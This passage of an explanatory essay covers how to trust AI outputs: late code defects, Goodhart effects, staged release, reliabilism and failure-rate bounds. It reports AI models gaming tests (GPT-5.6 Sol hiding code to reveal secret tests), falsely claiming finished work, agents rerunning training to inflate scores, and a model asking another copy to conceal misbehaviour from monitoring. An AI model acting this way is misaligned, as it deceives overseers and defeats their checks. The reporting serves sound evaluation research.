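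Much of the extra code may be correct but not yet released. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason releases rose so little is that people still have to review, combine and ship the code. They can't tell whether the new apps found few users because they were poor or because users take time to discover them. Downloads are also a poor measure of correctness, since people download an app before they know how well it works.

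### Defects that surface late

Evidence from longer periods is mixed, and it mostly concerns how hard AI-written code is to maintain rather than how often it fails. He and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026. An earlier study by He's team linked the coding tool Cursor to a lasting increase in the complexity of open-source projects. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written code introduces technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrite agents' code more often, and Xu and colleagues found that maintenance falls increasingly on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. But Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which new developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that the AI help had made the code harder to work with.

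Complexity and rewriting are proxy outcomes. They may lead to defects, but a project can become harder to maintain without becoming less correct. The controlled experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the observational studies, but code that one new developer can extend in an experiment may still become hard to manage after years of changes.

Security vulnerabilities are an extreme case of late discovery. A login page with a security flaw still works normally for honest users, so a year of ordinary use is little evidence that the page is secure. Waiting helps only if someone is looking for the flaw and the company would notice a break-in.

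Waiting also makes the answer less useful. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released three models that the company's developers could use for coding, and the company stopped using Cursor. A two-year study of code from 2025 would find more of the defects, but it would mostly describe tools that developers had stopped using.

### When success becomes the target

A measure of success also becomes weaker evidence once people use it as a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The software company had announced its measure in advance, so He and colleagues checked whether engineers had inflated it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. This is good evidence against splitting, but it doesn't show that the added code was worth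 having.

Training an AI system on a success measure can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct and pass the tests. Another 35 are wrong but pass because they detect the test inputs and return stored answers. Training rewards every pass equally, so the model learns to write more programs of both kinds. Afterwards, 400 of 1,000 programs are correct, and 480 of the other 600 also pass. The pass rate has risen from 34% to 88%, but the share of passing programs that are correct has fallen from about 90% to about 45%.

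In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the task length that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

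- about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discarded them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- over 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do within the rules. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success. The highest figure includes skill at finding loopholes. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

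METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones.

Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting impossible tasks, because any apparent success must be false. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because these tasks had no honest solution, the figures will overstate how often the models cheat on ordinary ones.

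A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model might only mean that the model had become better at hiding it. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had not trained it against its written reasoning. Punishing bad intentions there could have taught the model to stop writing them down.

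*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends avoiding the problem by training AI systems on how they work rather than on their measured results. The recommendation is meant for tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. However, a good procedure is harder to specify than a score, and a model can learn to produce work that only looks careful. The case for supervising the process is strongest when people can't wait for the result.

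### Decisions that can't wait

Some decisions can't safely be tested by their outcomes because nobody can undo a bad one. AI developers want AI systems to do more of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One product of this research is a safety case, an argument that a new system is safe enough to deploy. Testing a safety case by its outcome would mean deploying the system and risking the disaster the safety case is meant to prevent.

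Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can study its claims, or can look at its authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented so much detail. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect, who could invent it easily.

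AI researchers evaluate the process mostly by testing how it behaves on work that people can check and whether this carries over to work that they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. Researchers can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They can also examine the system's internal workings for signs of what it is optimizing for.

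Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments or mathematics can test, and less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. A safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to judge what the experiments show as a whole. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For instance, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training and see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the model's help.

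A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong objected that work to make AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue or by how many chips the world produces, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure may be permanent. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since a chatbot that misleads customers can sell more televisions, but a company can survive that mistake. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes are different but replies that evaluation problems also hold back other research, so companies have strong reasons to solve them.

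In a more detailed objection, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that in most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. But an overconfident safety case could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also expect training on human approval to leave AI-written research with the errors that people are least likely to notice.

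They point out that a safety case can fail even if every study in it is sound. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start out even, and each of five studies, on its own, would multiply them by 4. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. If all five rest on the same assumption and together amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds are 4 to 1 and the chance is 20%. AI systems that do such research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training.

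Bowkis and colleagues recommend research on how training carries over from easy tasks to hard ones and on how AI can help human judges. Both are also central to Carlsmith's plan. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these methods will become reliable enough before somebody has to rely on them. No result on levels 1 and 2 can settle that, because methods that work on those levels may still fail on level 3.

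### What automated researchers can already do

There is better evidence about the measurable part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents spent up to 48 hours on each fault, repeatedly proposing a training method, applying it for about 30 minutes and receiving scores on three to five benchmarks.

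The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising an honesty score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 therefore counts as 75% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that scored 80% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third got 0% overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark.

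For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a program in which an AI auditor invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour. The selected methods reduced the faults in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

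A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had repeated the same training to get a higher score by chance. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 identical runs will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Choosing the best of many honest attempts inflates scores in a similar way, which is why the unseen benchmark and the Petri audits are better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

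Even a carefully designed measure can miss side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model less capable, but their test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. All ten chosen methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audits, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

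The study is strong evidence that AI systems can reduce faults that people already know how to measure. It provides much less evidence about safety cases. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, and they note that new or rare faults have no benchmark scores for the agents to improve.

### What a limited release can detect

The best response to these problems is to release a system in stages. A developer first gives it to a small group, watches what happens, and gives it to more people only if nothing serious goes wrong. This replaces one large decision with several smaller ones, most of which the developer can reverse.

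A limited release is good at exposing failures that happen often, appear quickly and leave a trace, but finding rare failures may take far more use than a small group provides. The first users can be the developer's own staff. When OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and it shared these with METR. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether later models are just evading such monitoring, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems to find out.

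Staged release can also show what the system caused, if the developer chooses the first users by lottery and compares them with people still waiting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers chose for themselves when to start using AI. The early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing the two groups would have made the tools look far better than they were.

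Some failures appear only when many people use a system. If 5% of a company's developers double their output, reviewers have only about 5% more to read. At the company in the study, where most of the code eventually came from AI, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. A small pilot would have revealed the faster coding but not the strain on reviewers.

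Advice can also become wrong because many people follow it. Suppose the main road takes 40 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. A navigation system that sends 100 drivers down the side road in a trial saves each of them 19 minutes. If it later sends 5,000 drivers the same way, the trip takes 70 minutes. Similarly, attackers may ignore a system with a few hundred users and study it closely once it has millions.

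Each stage of a release also has to last longer than failures take to appear. A system that starts with 1% of its users and doubles that share every two weeks reaches everyone in 14 weeks. If a fault takes six months to appear, every stage will look successful, and everyone will have the system before anyone finds the fault.

For the advanced systems that concern Bowkis and colleagues, a developer can make the early stages of a trial safer by withholding access to money, other computers or important decisions. But the trial then shows only how the system behaves without that access, so the developer still has to predict how it will behave with it.

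## Whether a source's record can vouch for a new output

A nurse trusts a thermometer's readings without checking each one against a second instrument because somebody has tested the thermometer. If an AI system's earlier outputs were right, people can likewise accept a new one without checking it. This would avoid the work of checking every output and the wait to see how its use turns out, but it works only if the earlier outputs are good evidence about the new one.

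### Reliabilism

Philosophers call the general idea *reliabilism*. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to understand the process or prove that it works. Someone with good eyesight who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

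Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argued that people can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process. They called this view *computational reliabilism*, and Durán now applies it to algorithms in general, including AI systems.

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet. A track record is therefore only evidence of reliability. A program that has answered only three questions, all correctly, has a perfect record, but it may have been lucky, or the questions may have been easy.

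Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- its technical performance, such as its accuracy and how well it copes with unfamiliar inputs
- its scientific basis, meaning how well it implements concepts and theories from the field
- its reception by scientists and the public, through debate, replication and trials

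Durán illustrates the danger of relying on accuracy alone with a 2016 neural network meant to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. It was about 95% accurate, but almost entirely because it matched facial traits between the training and test databases. It used no theory of what leads people to commit crimes, so he thinks its accuracy was the wrong evidence for its reliability.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. Suppose a face-recognition program almost always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person. Humphreys thinks such an error can be bad enough that people should stop calling the program reliable, even though its success rate has hardly changed.

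Durán replies that errors are inevitable and that people should find out whether this one is systematic. If independent runs under similar conditions repeat the error, the program has a fault. Otherwise, the error may have been random, and people can go on trusting the program. This is a sensible way to diagnose faults, but a random error still belongs in the track record, because it harms the innocent person just as much. A simpler reply to Humphreys is that the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure does, so a program can be reliable enough to sort holiday photographs but not to identify suspects.

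### Duede's argument that past accuracy is not enough

The philosopher Eamon Duede is more sceptical about track records. Two of his papers from 2022 together support this argument:

1. If scientists present a model's output as a finding, they need to justify it.
2. The justification could come from the way the model reached the output, from the model's past accuracy, or from independent evidence.
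3. Nobody can evaluate the way a deep neural network reached its output.
4. Past accuracy alone is too weak.
5. So scientists need independent evidence.

Anyone with access to a neural network can read its billions of internal numbers, but usually nobody can explain what they mean in terms of the network's subject, such as proteins or earthquakes. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that this often doesn't matter, because scientists can use an output to decide what to investigate without presenting it as a finding.

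His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as its volume, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but couldn't say precisely how. In work published in 2021, researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time on knots outside its training data, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed.

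The researchers then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the network's predictions, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the knot's slope, and conjectured a formula that related it to the signature. They found knots that broke the formula, revised it and proved this theorem for every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)^(−3)

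Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is another geometric quantity and c is a constant. The network was wrong about roughly one test knot in five, but the theorem has no exceptions, because its proof doesn't use the network's predictions.

Duede's other example does not end in a proof. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake much better than the existing theory (an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.583). Scientists then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. They could judge a revised theory by how well it explained and predicted aftershocks, without knowing whether the network used the same quantities.

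These cases are good evidence that an unverified output can be useful in research, but they don't help someone who wants to use the output itself, such as a doctor with a diagnosis. For that use, the most controversial premise is that a source's past accuracy is too weak to justify relying on a new output. Duede (2022) gives several reasons for this premise in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*.

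Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. Durán describes a well-known program that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on whether the picture contained snow. If every wolf in the test set stands in snow and no husky does, this program gets the same perfect score as one that recognises the animals. Their outputs differ only on pictures unlike those in the test set, such as one of a husky in snow.

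Another reason is that unusual events are common in many real settings, so even a large test set leaves out most kinds of them. And because scientists can't interpret the network, they usually can't predict where it will fail.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but their reasons must differ from those for trusting instruments or human experts. His argument is strongest when a network's accuracy is the only evidence for trusting it. A scientist who also knows why the test cases resemble the new case has more evidence, and it isn't obvious that she needs to understand the network too.

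### Testing the whole workflow

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026) develops this reply. Rathkopf accepts that generative models, which produce complex outputs such as images or molecular structures, will always make some things up. There are about 10^130 possible proteins with 100 amino acids, for example, and no training set could contain enough information to determine the shape of each one. But scientists can build a *workflow* around the model, a series of steps that use existing knowledge to remove or flag its errors. Rathkopf argues that people should judge the reliability of this workflow rather than the model alone.

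His first example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and their interactions with other molecules. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains, so it can produce many different candidates for the same protein. Some regions of proteins have no stable shape, and the model may wrongly give these a neat, compact fold. The developers deal with this in several ways:

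1. They added an older model's predictions to the training data. The older model draws shapeless regions as long, loose loops, and training on these greatly reduced the number of invented folds, but didn't eliminate them.
2. They trained a separate part of the network to predict errors. It estimates how far each candidate is from the structure that an experiment would find.
3. They rank the candidates using these estimates and some rules from chemistry and biology. A candidate loses points if atoms from different chains overlap. It gains points if more of the protein is exposed to its surroundings, since shapeless regions tend to be loose.
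4. They give users the top candidate with a score called pLDDT for each atom, which predicts how accurate the structure is around that atom.

The developers also tested these safeguards on data they hadn't used in training. The ranking procedure picked more accurate structures when it had more candidates, and low pLDDT scores correctly identified shapeless regions in proteins that were new to the model.

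Users need the scores as well as the ranking because a ranking shows only which candidate is best. If every candidate contains the same invented fold, the top-ranked one will too, and the user will have to notice the low score.

### Weather forecasts with some impossible members

Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a model that generates weather forecasts. Small errors in measurements of today's weather grow quickly, so forecasters usually calculate many possible futures, called an *ensemble*, which takes a lot of computing power. SEEDS starts with a few conventional forecasts and generates many more from them, typically 512, each a complete map of the world's weather on a future date.

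Some of these maps may be physically impossible. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a column of warm air has to be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map could, for instance, pair a temperature and a pressure that are each plausible but can't occur together. There are too many such combinations to test for, and the developers acknowledge that they can't rule out impossible maps.

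The forecasts can still be useful because each map is a small part of the whole. If 5 of the 512 are wrong, they can change the forecast probability of rain by at most about one percentage point. If 100 share the same error, they can change it by almost 20 points. Rathkopf therefore adds the condition that bad maps must be neither too common nor too similar.

This protection is weakest for rare events, which are a major reason to want large ensembles. A storm with a 1% chance should appear in about 5 of the 512 maps, so five bad maps could double its apparent probability or hide it completely.

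An ensemble can give wrong probabilities even if it contains no bad maps. If it rains in 30 of 100 maps, the chance of rain may not be 30%, because the maps come from the modellers' choices and aren't a random sample of possible futures. The SEEDS paper corrects for known biases and compares the resulting probabilities with held-back weather data, using measures such as the Brier score.

A weather model's success on past weather is a reason to trust its new forecasts only if future conditions resemble past ones in the ways that affect its performance. Meteorologists need to know a lot about weather to judge this. Rathkopf concludes that their inference is more demanding than expecting past success to continue.

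For nearly all of AlphaFold's predictions, the workflow and its record are the only evidence anyone will have. AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million structures, while the main database of structures, most of them found by experiment, had about 170,000 in 2020. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that most scientists who use AlphaFold's structures take them at face value. Drug researchers test the molecules they eventually choose, not the protein structures they started from. These facts weaken the objection that people trust AlphaFold because they can test its predictions in a laboratory, and SEEDS because they can wait and see what the weather does, rather than because of these safeguards.

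### Errors whose causes nobody knows

Ramón Alvarado has objected to this kind of trust for several years. In *Machine Guessing, Pigeon Superstition and Trust in AI* (2020), he compares image-recognition programs to pigeons, which can also learn to identify patterns. He accepts that such success can be useful in practice but thinks science, medicine and policy require more.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) applies the objection to Durán's theory. As Rathkopf explains it, Alvarado holds that people can't judge a model reliable enough for rigorous work unless they know how and why it fails. They generally can't learn this about a deep neural network, because they can't trace its errors to particular steps in the computation. Reliabilists must therefore either explain what happens inside the model, which their theory was meant to make unnecessary, or accept that their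 standard is too low for rigorous science.

Rathkopf answers that people can manage errors without knowing what causes them, as long as they know when the errors tend to occur and understand the subject well enough to recognise or limit them. AlphaFold's developers knew that the network invents folds in shapeless regions of proteins, and that those regions are in fact loose. That was enough to build a ranking procedure and a warning without finding the part of the network that invents the folds.

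This is a good answer for kinds of error that people already know about, but it's less convincing for others, since nobody can design a filter for an error they haven't thought of. Durán discusses a patient called Kathryn, whom the prescription-monitoring program NarxCare wrongly flagged as a drug user who was shopping around for prescriptions. Her pets' medicines were listed under her name, and nobody had allowed for this. Checking her medical history could have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to doubt the program first.

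Both of Rathkopf's workflows depend on mature sciences, and he accepts that where people lack comparable knowledge of the subject, they may be unable to build a reliable workflow at all. This limit excludes some of the outputs that are hardest to check in other ways. For example, a safety case for a new kind of AI system concerns something people understand much less well than proteins or weather.

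### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose somebody has tested a system n times and found no failures. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

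p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the bound is just under 1%. The number of trials grows quickly for lower failure rates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 470 trials in total to support a rate below 1%.

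The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, about one of them will probably have no failures in 300 trials, and publishing only that version's record would be misleading.

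Some products need very low failure rates. A service that gives a billion answers a day and fails once in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. For software that controls aircraft, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such a rate. By the 3/n rule, the testing would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together, because the programs may fail on the same inputs.

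Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They also doubted that adding other evidence, such as good design practices, could justify enough confidence when the target is one in a billion.

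The bound requires someone to determine whether each output in the trials was correct. Experts spent a day and a half refereeing each submission in First Proof's second batch, so refereeing 300 research proofs at that rate would take them about 450 working days. Career advice might take decades to show results. A track record can therefore spare people from checking new outputs only if they have already checked enough old ones, either when the system produced them or after somebody used them.

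Mistakes in that checking weaken the bound. If the checker notices only half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failures support a failure rate below 2%, not 1%. If the checker can never detect one kind of failure, the trials provide no evidence about that kind.

The unusual events that worry Duede don't invalidate the bound on the failure rate if the trials are a random sample of real use. Unusual cases are then as likely to appear in the trials as in real use, however many kinds there are. But the bound doesn't limit the harm a failure does, so a trading program that makes a small profit on 300 days could still lose everything on the next one.

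### When the record no longer applies

The 3/n rule also assumes that the new output comes from the same process, under the same conditions, as the ones in the trials. Durán gives the example of software that worked on the Ariane 4 rocket and was reused in Ariane 5. Its successful flights had all been on Ariane 4, where conditions were different. On Ariane 5's first flight, the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it, which can't hold numbers above 32,767. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán notes that formal verification would have detected the problem before the launch.

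The conditions a system works in can also change while the system stays the same. A face-recognition program that worked well in 2019 could make many mistakes a year later, when people wore surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in such a program, not abandoning it, until the old conditions return or the developers produce a version that can handle masks. That is reasonable when people can see the change, as they could with masks, but it helps less when, say, customers gradually start asking a chatbot a different kind of question.

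*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that evidence for reliability that once seemed compelling may become less convincing as new methods and standards appear. A record is also less informative if developers trained the system to do well on the same tests, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

When a model is updated, the old version's record can still greatly reduce the testing the new version needs. In an invented example, the old version fails 0.1% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the update has introduced a fault that spoils 5% of outputs. Before testing, the new version's expected failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times the old rate. If 60 new trials are clean, the chance of the fault drops to about 0.5% and the expected failure rate to about 0.13%.

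But this works only because the fault would spoil many outputs. If it would spoil just 0.5% of them, 60 clean trials would lower the probability of the fault only from 10% to about 8%. Someone who has no idea what an update might have changed has little reason to use the old record.

### Which earlier outputs to count

Even when the version and conditions are the same, people have to decide which earlier outputs to compare with the new one. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 960 of 1,000 test questions correctly, or 96%. It answers 911 of the 920 questions about common conditions correctly (99%), but only 49 of the 80 about rare ones (61%). A patient who asks about a rare condition should use the 61% figure to judge how reliable the answer is.

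The patient may also be a child, and perhaps only four of the test questions were about rare conditions in children. Even if the chatbot answered all four correctly, the exact version of the bound would allow a failure rate of up to 53%. Narrowing the group of earlier outputs makes it more relevant to the new one but leaves less evidence. Durán cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that anyone who calls a process reliable needs a method for deciding which range of cases to measure its reliability over.

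Statistics alone can't determine which group to use, because every output belongs to many. Knowledge of the subject helps. A doctor has good reason to think that a condition's rarity affects the chatbot's accuracy, and little reason to think that the day of the week does. But NarxCare's mistake about Kathryn shows how easily people can miss a group that matters, in her case pet owners.

### What a confidence score adds

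A system can make this choice easier by giving each output a confidence score, as AlphaFold 3 does. Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 outputs and gives them calibrated scores, which match the share of outputs that are correct:

| Confidence score | Outputs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| 54% | 200 | 108 | 92 |

Without the scores, a user knows only that each output has a 90% chance of being correct. The scores let the user rely on the 800 high-scoring outputs and check the other 200. If those checks are accurate, they will find 92 of the 100 errors with a fifth of the work of checking all 1,000 outputs.

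A system's scores can be calibrated without helping anyone decide which outputs to check. If 90% of its outputs are right, for example, it could give every output a score of 90% and be calibrated. To be useful, the scores also have to differ between outputs that are likely to be right and outputs that aren't.

A high score still doesn't establish that a particular output is correct. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares this with a lottery in which one ticket in a million wins. A ticket holder knows she will almost certainly lose, but she doesn't know that she will lose. The paper argues that someone who knows only AlphaFold's success rate similarly lacks scientific knowledge of a particular protein's structure. It does conclude that AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge, but because its predictions may follow from a principle of protein folding that the network has learned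 and no human can access.

For many decisions the probability is enough. A chemist choosing which of 50 proteins to study first can reasonably start with the ones whose structures have the highest scores. The distinction matters more when people combine many outputs. If a model of a cell uses 100 structures, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 37%.

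People also have to test the scores, and the same limits apply. A chatbot whose scores are calibrated for common conditions may be overconfident in rare ones, and an update can change its scores as well as its answers. Very high scores need the most evidence. To support a claim that outputs with a certain score are wrong less than once in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials at that score without an error, and trials with lower scores don't count.
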